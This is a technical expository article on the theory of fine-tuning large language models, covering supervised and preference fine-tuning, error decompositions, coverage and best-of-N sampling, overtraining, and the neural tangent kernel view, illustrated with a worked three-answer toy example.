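# Theoretical guarantees for fine-tuning large language models

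## Fine-tuning and what a guarantee about it says

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. The earlier training, called pre-training, uses a very large corpus and produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning uses far less data, which developers choose to produce a particular behaviour, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pre-trained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

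A theoretical guarantee about fine-tuning is a theorem that the trained model will come within a certain distance of some standard if the model, the data and the training procedure meet certain conditions. Developers mostly work without such theorems, trying a recipe and measuring the result. A theorem can give them a reason to expect the result on models and data that nobody has tried yet, along with explicit conditions for that expectation.

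### Language models as policies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3). Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

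Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Seen this way, the model is a policy: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state of an environment. Fine-tuning theory usually treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. As Lambert explains, the response earns a single score and does not determine the next prompt, so the usual long chain of states and actions shrinks to one step. (For a model that acts over many turns, the longer chain comes back.)

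A toy case is small enough to check by hand. Take one prompt with three possible answers: $a$ is wrong, $b$ is half right and $c$ is correct, with true scores 0, 0.5 and 1. The base model, meaning the model from which fine-tuning starts, gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Its expected score is

$$J(\pi_0) = 0.70 \cdot 0 + 0.29 \cdot 0.5 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.155$$

A policy that always answers $c$ scores 1. Real prompts differ from this one mainly in having far more possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can list them all with their scores, so both training and theory have to work from samples.

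Pre-training adjusts $\theta$ to make the corpus probable. For $N$ documents, the loss is the average negative log-probability

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j})$$

and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice developers estimate the gradient from a small batch of data and use a variant called AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

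### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest signal for fine-tuning is a set of prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of those responses. If $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi^E$ the policy of the expert who wrote the responses, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi^E(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

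This is the pre-training loss on different data, except that developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. They also use a lower learning rate. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model whose peak learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pre-training and $10^{-5}$ in SFT.

In the toy case, suppose that the only demonstration is $c$ and the weights are three numbers, one per answer, whose exponentials are proportional to the answers' probabilities. One gradient step with $\eta = 1$ changes the three numbers by −0.70, −0.29 and +0.99. The probabilities become about 0.588, 0.367 and 0.045, and the expected score rises from 0.155 to 0.229. The half-right answer $b$ also became more likely, although no demonstration contained it.

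Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that minimising the SFT loss is the same problem as minimising a KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The SFT loss equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of the expert's policy, which training cannot change. The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it is not symmetric. For a base policy $\pi_0 = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01)$ and a much-changed policy $\pi_1 = (0.20, 0.30, 0.50)$, using natural logarithms, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_0) \approx 1.72$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi_1) \approx 0.83$. The first is larger because of the answer $c$, which is fifty times more probable under $\pi_1$ than under $\pi_0$. The logarithm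 of that ratio has a weight of 0.50 in the first sum and contributes 1.96. In the second sum its sign is reversed and its weight is only 0.01, so it contributes −0.04.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the model cannot match the expert. Suppose the expert chooses among three answers with probabilities (0.01, 0.495, 0.495), and only two policies are available, a uniform one and a concentrated one with probabilities (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The SFT direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi)$, is 0.36 for the uniform policy and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so it favours the uniform policy. The reverse direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^E)$, is 0.91 and 0.63, so it favours the concentrated policy. Researchers call the first behaviour mode covering and the second mode seeking. SFT heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to anything the expert does, so the model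 may put a third of its probability on an answer that the expert almost never gives.

Both directions would have led to the expert's own policy if it had been available. Theorems on fine-tuning often assume this condition, called realisability, which means that training searches a class of policies (or reward functions) that contains the one sought.

### Learning from comparisons and rewards

Writing ideal responses is slow and costly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write a perfect one, particularly for qualities such as tone or harmlessness that have no single correct wording. Preference fine-tuning uses such comparisons. Nearly all of its theory rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a labeller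 prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula follows if labellers perceive each score with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and choose whichever response looks better. With the toy scores, a labeller prefers $c$ to $a$ with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and $c$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing, and the absolute level cannot be recovered from comparisons. Multiplying the scores by 10 does change the predictions (the 0.73 becomes 0.99995), because the scale of the scores encodes how reliable the labellers are. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$.

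A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by maximizing the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If the score is a linear function of fixed features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, and a lot of theory covers this case.

Rewards are the third kind of signal. The policy generates responses, a scorer rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. The scorer may be a reward model or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. Unlike demonstrations, these responses come from the policy itself, so what it can learn depends on what it generates. The toy base model, for example, generates $c$ once in a hundred attempts, so $c$ is rarely scored at first.

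Developers combine the three signals. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs, and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then distil them into one model. A theorem normally describes a single stage of such a sequence, and the "base model" in its premises is the model produced by the previous stage.

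### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has premises, a quantity it bounds, and the bound itself. A complete guarantee is possible in the toy case.

Suppose an expert with policy $\pi^E$ answers the prompt $n$ times, independently. Suppose also that the policy class contains every distribution over the three answers, and that SFT reaches the exact minimum of its loss on these $n$ demonstrations. The minimum is then the policy $\hat\pi$ that copies the observed frequencies, and its expected score is the average score of the $n$ demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

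$$\Pr\big[J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 demonstrations, the trained policy therefore falls short of the expert by less than 0.13 with probability at least 95%. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations.

The theorem bounds the gap between the fine-tuned model's score and the expert's, so it also holds for a bad expert. If the expert's expected score is 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the model scores at least about 0.07, which is less than the base model's 0.155. The theorem also covers only this one prompt. A theorem for real models needs further premises about how learning on some prompts carries over to the rest.

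Exact minimisation is the hardest assumption to defend outside the toy case, where it seems harmless. Zeng and colleagues report a recent result of the same general form for imitation learning, in which the bound on the gap to the expert does not worsen as tasks grow longer. The result requires the exact minimum of the SFT loss. For neural networks this loss is non-convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the remaining error reduces performance.

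### Three ways to fall short

Optimisation error occurs when training fails to reach the optimum of its objective. Statistical error occurs when there is too little data or the data doesn't cover the relevant cases. Specification error occurs when the objective differs from what the developers wanted.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard way to separate the first two. Measure every loss on the true distribution. Let $R_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest loss that any function could reach, $R_{\text{class}}$ the lowest within the model class, $R_{\text{data}}$ the loss of the model in the class that fits the training data best, and $R_{\text{out}}$ the loss of the model that training actually delivers. Then

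$$R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{best}} = (R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{data}}) + (R_{\text{data}} - R_{\text{class}}) + (R_{\text{class}} - R_{\text{best}})$$

The brackets hold, in order, the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. Estimation error is the statistical error, and realisability sets the approximation error to zero. The last two terms cannot be negative, but the first can, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be. Suppose the expert answers $b$ and $c$ equally often and the only demonstration is $c$. Exact minimisation puts all probability on $c$, so its loss on the expert's true distribution is infinite. The single gradient step computed earlier lowers that loss from 2.92 to 2.05, so stopping there makes the optimisation error negative. Stopping early can thus limit overfitting, which is one reason a theorem about exact minimisers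 may poorly describe a training run that works.

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, shows how loosely practice and proof can be connected, because practitioners kept using it while the results about its convergence changed. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original Adam paper contained a convergence proof, that later researchers constructed a problem on which Adam fails to converge, and that others then proved it converges with suitable settings.

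Statistical error depends as much on where the data lies as on how much there is. If labellers compare 1,000 pairs of answers drawn from the toy base model, only about 20 pairs will contain $c$ alongside another answer, and only about six will set $c$ against $b$. With six votes and a true preference of 62% for $c$, $b$ still wins a majority about 15% of the time and ties another 26%. Theorems rule out this situation with a coverage assumption, which requires the base model or the dataset to give good responses enough probability.

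More data does not correct specification error. Suppose labellers like the confident tone of the wrong answer $a$, so that their choices follow the scores 1.2, 0.5 and 1. Unlimited comparisons recover those scores up to a constant. A policy that maximises them always answers $a$, and its true score drops from 0.155 to 0. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises the problem by splitting the reward into a true component and a spurious one that the preference data happens to favour. In its two-point example, training lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive beforehand. Practitioners limit the damage by penalising the KL divergence from a reference model, with weight $\beta$.

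A theorem usually controls one of these errors and assumes the other two are absent. The toy guarantee bounds only statistical error, since its premises rule out optimisation error and the "true score" is correct by definition. Some results cover two of the errors. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides the shortfall of a trained policy into two statistical terms and an optimisation term, and bounds the optimisation term by the size of the gradient where training stops, under a coverage assumption on the features. However, this term measures the distance to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best point, and the result does not cover whether the reward is worth maximising.

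### Where the theory sits

Research on these questions is scattered. In a January 2026 survey, Gan and colleagues sort the theory of language models into six stages, from data preparation to evaluation, and call theoretical understanding "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering. They place supervised fine-tuning in the training stage, under "Guarantees of Model Tuning". They put preference and reward methods in a separate alignment stage, where the two basic problems they name are whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable and whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or draws out those it already had. Much of the work they list under "guarantees" concerns methods that train only a small number of weights. The theorems there mostly establish what such methods can represent and whether training converges, rather than how good the resulting answers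 are.

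## What the pre-trained model must already contain

A developer can fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples, which is far too few to teach a language from nothing, so the base model must already contain most of what the fine-tuned model needs. Theorists first tried to measure this with the pre-training loss. More recent work looks at how much probability the base model gives to good responses.

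### From pre-training loss to downstream error

A language model can classify film reviews using only next-word prediction. We append "This film was" to a review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "awful" as the next word. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2021) built a theorem on this observation in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They call a classification task natural if a linear classifier can solve it with a small error $\tau$ using only the true next-word probabilities.

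Suppose the classifier's weights are at most $B$ in size and the model's average next-word loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. That excess loss is the KL divergence from the true next-word distribution to the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ allows the two sets of probabilities to differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in total. The same classifier, applied to the model's probabilities, therefore has an error of at most

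$$\tau + B\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, corrects for the mismatch between corpus and task. Every text in the task must be at least $\gamma$ times as probable in the corpus as in the task. With $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a perfect match ($\gamma = 1$) adds 0.14 to the error bound, while $\gamma = 0.01$ adds 1.41, which makes the bound useless.

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, replace the naturalness premise with a model of how text arises. A random sequence of hidden states (roughly, topics) generates the words, and the label depends on the hidden states behind the input. Wei et al. also assume that the pre-trained model predicts word probabilities exactly. Training a linear classifier on its outputs (head tuning) then solves the task if the hidden states' word distributions are linearly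 independent. Without that condition, different probabilities for the hidden states could produce identical word predictions, and no classifier could tell them apart. Prompt tuning, which also learns an artificial prefix for the input, needs independence only among the states that matter for the task, because the prefix can suppress the others.

Both results concern classification. When a model generates text, excess loss accumulates at every token, so a small loss per token can add up to a large loss over a 1,000-token response. The average also doesn't show where the loss falls, and a model can predict text very well while almost never producing the one response that solves a problem.

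### Coverage

Coverage compares a base model $\pi_0$ with a policy $\pi$ that one would like to reach. In Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi) = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

In the three-answer example, the policy that always answers $c$ has a coefficient of $1/0.01 = 100$. A single neglected response can make the coefficient enormous, even one that $\pi$ itself rarely gives. For this reason Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work with a coverage profile, which records how often large ratios occur:

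$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the probability that a response drawn from $\pi$ is at least $N$ times less likely under the base model than under $\pi$, so a small value means good coverage. For $\pi = (0.20, 0.30, 0.50)$ and the usual base model, the probability ratios of $\pi$ to the base model for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.29, 1.03 and 50, so the profile is 0.5 for every $N$ from 2 to 50 and zero beyond 50.

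The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and cross-entropy is that divergence plus a constant. The profile describes the ratio's whole distribution, including its upper tail. Two models can therefore rank one way by cross-entropy and the other way by coverage. Suppose the training text answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and compare two models of it:

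| Model | Probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ | Chance of at least one $c$ in 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.94, 0.0599, 0.0001 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.70 | 0 | 99.8% |

The skewed model predicts the text better. If $c$ is the correct answer, the uniform model is by far the better place to start.

### Best-of-N sampling

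The last column of the table describes best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces $N$ responses to a prompt and a scorer keeps the best. It changes no weights, but Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's best-of-N results strongly predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N is also simple enough for exact statements in both directions.

Coverage is sufficient to bound how far best-of-N falls short of any comparison policy $\pi$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi\|\pi_0) \le 1/2$ for some $M$. If $N \ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the expected reward of best-of-N is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi\|\pi_0) + \varepsilon$ below $\pi$'s. For the policy that always answers $c$, the profile drops to zero just above $M = 100$, so about 600 draws guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05. An exact calculation shows that fewer draws are enough.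 The base model misses $c$ in all $N$ draws with probability $0.99^N$, which first falls below 5% at $N = 299$. With 100 draws, the probability of finding $c$ is only 63%.

The proof of necessity constructs a reward that is 1 for exactly those responses that are at least $2N$ times less likely under the base model than under $\pi$, and 0 for the rest. The expected reward of $\pi$ is then $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. A single draw from the base model is a rewarded response with probability at most $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}(\pi\|\pi_0)/(2N)$, so $N$ draws include one with probability at most $\tfrac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The shortfall relative to $\pi$ is therefore at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}(\pi\|\pi_0)$.

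The necessity result holds for at least one reward function, but not necessarily for all. A base model can cover a particular expert badly and still do well, because it reaches correct answers in other ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for mathematical reasoning, where only the final answer may matter. Coverage of final answers is then enough, and it is never worse than coverage of entire solutions. The paper does not determine the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning.

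### Why next-token prediction produces coverage

Developers do not train for coverage. They minimise cross-entropy, and the obvious way to get from one to the other is the inequality

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\|\hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\|\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution that produced the training text and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. It implies that about $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough for a shortfall of order $\varepsilon$, if $\pi_D$ itself succeeds reasonably often. However, the divergence here is for whole responses, and it tends to grow with their length $H$. Chen and colleagues exhibit a class of models with a single parameter in which, for any way of choosing a model from the class, some $\pi_D$ makes the divergence at least $H/4n$ after $n$ training examples, with probability at least 1/4. With 10,000 examples of 4,000 tokens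 each, that is 0.1, and a shortfall of 0.01 calls for some 22,000 draws. At 8,000 tokens the same calculation calls for 485 million.

The coverage principle is their finding that this calculation is far too pessimistic. For example, suppose the training text follows the toy base probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and a model is fitted to 100 answers by copying their frequencies. There is a 37% chance that $c$ never appears. The fitted model then gives $c$ probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but it still covers 99% of the text.

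The general theorem assumes that $\pi_D$ is realisable, and it concerns the exact maximum-likelihood model. Let $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ be the number of models needed to approximate every member of the model class to within $\alpha$ in log-probability, a standard measure of how rich a class is. Then for $N \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\|\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal N(\alpha)}{n} + \alpha\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal N(c_0\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

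where $c_0$ is a fixed constant. The term in braces is the usual statistical price of learning a distribution, here divided by $\log N$. The remaining term measures the class only at a coarse resolution, so it shrinks as $N$ grows. Neither contains the largest possible probability ratio, which can be exponential in $H$ and which general bounds on the KL divergence have to include. This is the sense in which coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

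In the proof, a model that gives a training example $N$ times less probability than $\pi_D$ does has a log-likelihood $\log N$ lower on that example. If this happens on a fraction $\kappa$ of the $n$ examples, the total shortfall is $\kappa n \log N$. Overfitting the other examples could offset this, but a one-sided concentration bound limits that gain however extreme the probability ratios are, so a model with a large $\kappa$ cannot have the highest likelihood. The coverage profile counts each response the model misses once, whereas a bound on the KL divergence would also have to control how little probability the model gives those responses.

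The bound still depends on the length $H$, but only logarithmically for models that are linear in $d$ fixed features. When $d$ is arbitrarily large, the bound depends instead on what Chen and colleagues call the inherent variance, which adds up how unpredictable the features are at each token. This variance is small when most tokens are almost fully predictable from the previous ones. If every token is highly uncertain, the variance grows in proportion to $H$, and so does the amount of data required.

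The theorem also leaves out the optimiser. For the same linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that worsens in proportion to $H$. Some prompts produce gradients so large that the learning rate must be small, and the model then makes hardly any progress on other prompts. Dividing each batch's gradient by its norm removes the dependence on $H$. They suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, which rescales gradients in a related way, has the same advantage.

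Without realisability, coverage can worsen even as cross-entropy falls. In one experiment, small transformers learned to write out paths through layered graphs. The fine-tuning data was a 90/10 mix of two kinds of graph, which had opposite rules for choosing among the valid paths and were too hard for the model to tell apart. Cross-entropy fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, and the success rate of best-of-N worsened with it.

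A simplified calculation reproduces the effect. If a model's predictions cannot depend on which rule applies, cross-entropy is lowest when the model follows the rules with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the rarer rule's path ten times less likely than it should be. Following each rule half the time gives a higher cross-entropy, but makes each path at most two times less likely than it should be. Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints with a tournament that estimates coverage instead of cross-entropy, and the tournament chose better checkpoints in this experiment. They designed the task to produce a conflict between cross-entropy and coverage, so the experiment shows that the conflict can occur, but not how often it does in large models.

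Fine-tuning needs the pre-trained model to cover the training text, and it also needs the text to cover the task. If $\pi_D$ answers correctly 10% of the time, a coverage failure of $\varepsilon$ on the text can become a failure of $10\varepsilon$ on the task. In the toy case, the text contains the correct answer $c$ 1% of the time, so the factor is 100. The fitted model missed that 1%, so its failure on the task is 100%.

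### A lower bound for algorithms that explore

Best-of-N draws responses from the base model without using the rewards of earlier draws. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns from those rewards cannot find good responses with far fewer draws.

In their framework the algorithm seeks a policy with high reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model. It may sample from the base model, or from any policy that reweights the base model according to a linear score:

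$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ features, which the algorithm sees only for responses it has sampled, and $\theta$ is a vector of length at most 1. The best policy belongs to this class, and rewards range over an interval of length 1. Suppose an algorithm succeeds on every such problem whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. Then either it requests rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or the number of samples it draws is at least of order

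$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}$$

The construction has one prompt and one hidden good response, $y^*$, which the base model rarely produces. A reweighted policy produces $y^*$ with reasonable probability only if $\theta$ points almost exactly in the direction $\theta^*$, with $\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle \ge 1-\beta$. An algorithm can search for this direction, but in $d$ dimensions it would need exponentially many attempts, which gives the first term. Or it can sample from the base model until it draws $y^*$, which takes about $C$ draws.

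The penalty limits how large the coverage coefficient can get. The best penalised policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so with rewards between 0 and 1 no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the base model. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy is about (0.448, 0.505, 0.047) and its coverage coefficient is 4.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy answers $c$ 83% of the time and the coefficient is 83. A strong penalty therefore makes the search easier by setting a target that is closer to the base model and has lower expected reward. The ceiling $e^{1/\beta}$ rises quickly as $\beta$ falls. Even its square root, $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, is 148 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

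The theorem bounds the number of samples, which measures computation, and not the number of rewards, which come from human or automatic judgements. Foster and colleagues point to an existing algorithm, XPO, for which the number of rewards grows only with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ however poor the coverage, but no one knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way that those of earlier pairs did not. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, multiplied by factors polynomial in the other quantities, but the number of rewards does not depend on coverage.

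An algorithm can get around the bound when it can build responses in steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. The coefficient is about a million for the whole solution but only 2 for each step. Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step replaces the coefficient for whole responses with its counterpart for single tokens, provided that a model of the same linear form, generating one token at a time, can represent the best policy. This is a strong assumption, because the model must then identify a promising beginning before the rest of the response exists.

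These limits apply to finding good responses. Reinforcement learning has the separate problem that gradient steps may be too small to make use of a rare success. Preference methods that never sample need their dataset to provide the coverage instead.

### When longer pre-training hurts

Coverage depends only on a model's output probabilities, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and two models with identical outputs can react differently to the same update. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found evidence that models respond worse to these updates as pre-training goes on.

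Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same data, choosing the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task. The base models improved steadily with more pre-training. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored lower than the one with 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

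The differences are small, and they are confounded because all the checkpoints came from one training run with a declining learning rate, so those trained on more tokens had also stopped at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues removed the confound by pre-training their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding a fixed amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had trained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each model of 30 million parameters, more pre-training eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the six datasets, and prediction of the original web text for four. A smaller learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

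Springer and colleagues base their theory on a two-layer linear network that learns a matrix. The network learns the matrix's singular values in order of size, so it learns more of them the longer it is pre-trained. Fine-tuning then moves each learned value from its pre-training target $\sigma$ towards a new target $\sigma'$, and leaves unlearned values at zero. After fine-tuning, an unlearned value adds $\sigma^2$ to the pre-training loss, while a learned value that has fully adapted adds $(\sigma'-\sigma)^2$, which is larger whenever $\sigma' > 2\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma' = 3$, for example, learning the value during pre-training raises its contribution from 1 to 4. They prove that if the two tasks differ enough in this way, pre-training beyond a certain point always increases the pre-training loss measured after fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the starting model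 delays that point, but the network then fits the new task less closely.

This explains forgetting better than it explains the AlpacaEval result. In the same linear network without the penalty, a value still at zero adds $\sigma'^2$ to the loss on the new task and a fully adapted one adds nothing, so longer pre-training can only help on that task. The decline on the fine-tuning task must therefore come from something the linear analysis leaves out.

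It is also unclear how far the effect extends. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that a better next-token predictor can be a worse starting point. A 2022 study by Hong Liu and co-authors found that training past convergence improved transfer to new tasks, but Springer and colleagues reply that pre-training on web text rarely converges. They saw no overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In the smaller model, the decline began at 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when the decline begins, but if it does, widely used models are close to the range where the problem appeared.

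## When fine-tuning behaves like a linear model

Developers sometimes adjust more than 100 million weights using only a few dozen examples, and the fine-tuned model still does well on new inputs. This is surprising because that many weights could fit a few dozen examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new inputs. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) propose that fine-tuning often changes the model so little that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Pre-training has already produced the features, and fine-tuning only changes how the model combines them.

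### The kernel regime

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output of the model for an input $x$. For a film review it might be the score of the word "great" minus the score of "terrible", before the model converts these raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta)$ records how quickly the output changes with each weight. Fine-tuning is in the kernel regime if it meets two conditions:

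- Linearisation: at each step, the output changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, $f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx \langle \nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1}),\, \theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\rangle$.
- Fixed features: the gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning, $\nabla f(x;\theta_t) \approx \nabla f(x;\theta_0)$.

Suppose that step $t$ uses a single training example $x_t$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $\chi_t \nabla f(x_t;\theta_{t-1})$, where $\chi_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ this derivative is $f-y$, the error. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights by $-\eta\chi_t\nabla f(x_t;\theta_{t-1})$. Substituting this into the linearisation condition, and replacing both gradients with their starting values, gives

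$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t), \qquad K(x,x') = \langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0), \nabla f(x';\theta_0)\rangle$$

The size of the change is the learning rate times the error times the inner product of two gradients. This inner product is the neural tangent kernel, $K$.

Take a model with two weights whose gradient is $(1, 0)$ for a training input and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a test input. The inner product of the training gradient with itself is 1, and with the test gradient it is 0.6. Moving the training output by 1 therefore moves the test output by 0.6. (A later theorem on spillover, the effect of fine-tuning on inputs that the data did not target, relies on the same regime.)

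The formula also explains why one SFT step on $c$ in the three-answer example raised the probability of $b$. If the output is an answer's log-probability, the gradients at the start are $(-0.70, -0.29, 0.99)$ for $c$ and $(-0.70, 0.71, -0.01)$ for $b$. Their inner product is 0.27, which is positive because raising the probability of either answer lowers that of $a$. The formula predicts a probability of 0.38 for $b$ after the step, and the exact value is 0.367.

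The formula holds for any network if the steps are small enough and the gradients are taken at the current weights instead of the starting ones. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives this result but calls the general kernel hopeless to work with, because it sums over every weight and changes throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks that start from suitable random weights. Pre-trained models have finite width, and their weights are not random. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the proof that the linear approximation holds throughout training covers squared loss, infinite width and random initialisation, while the support for pre-trained language models is empirical.

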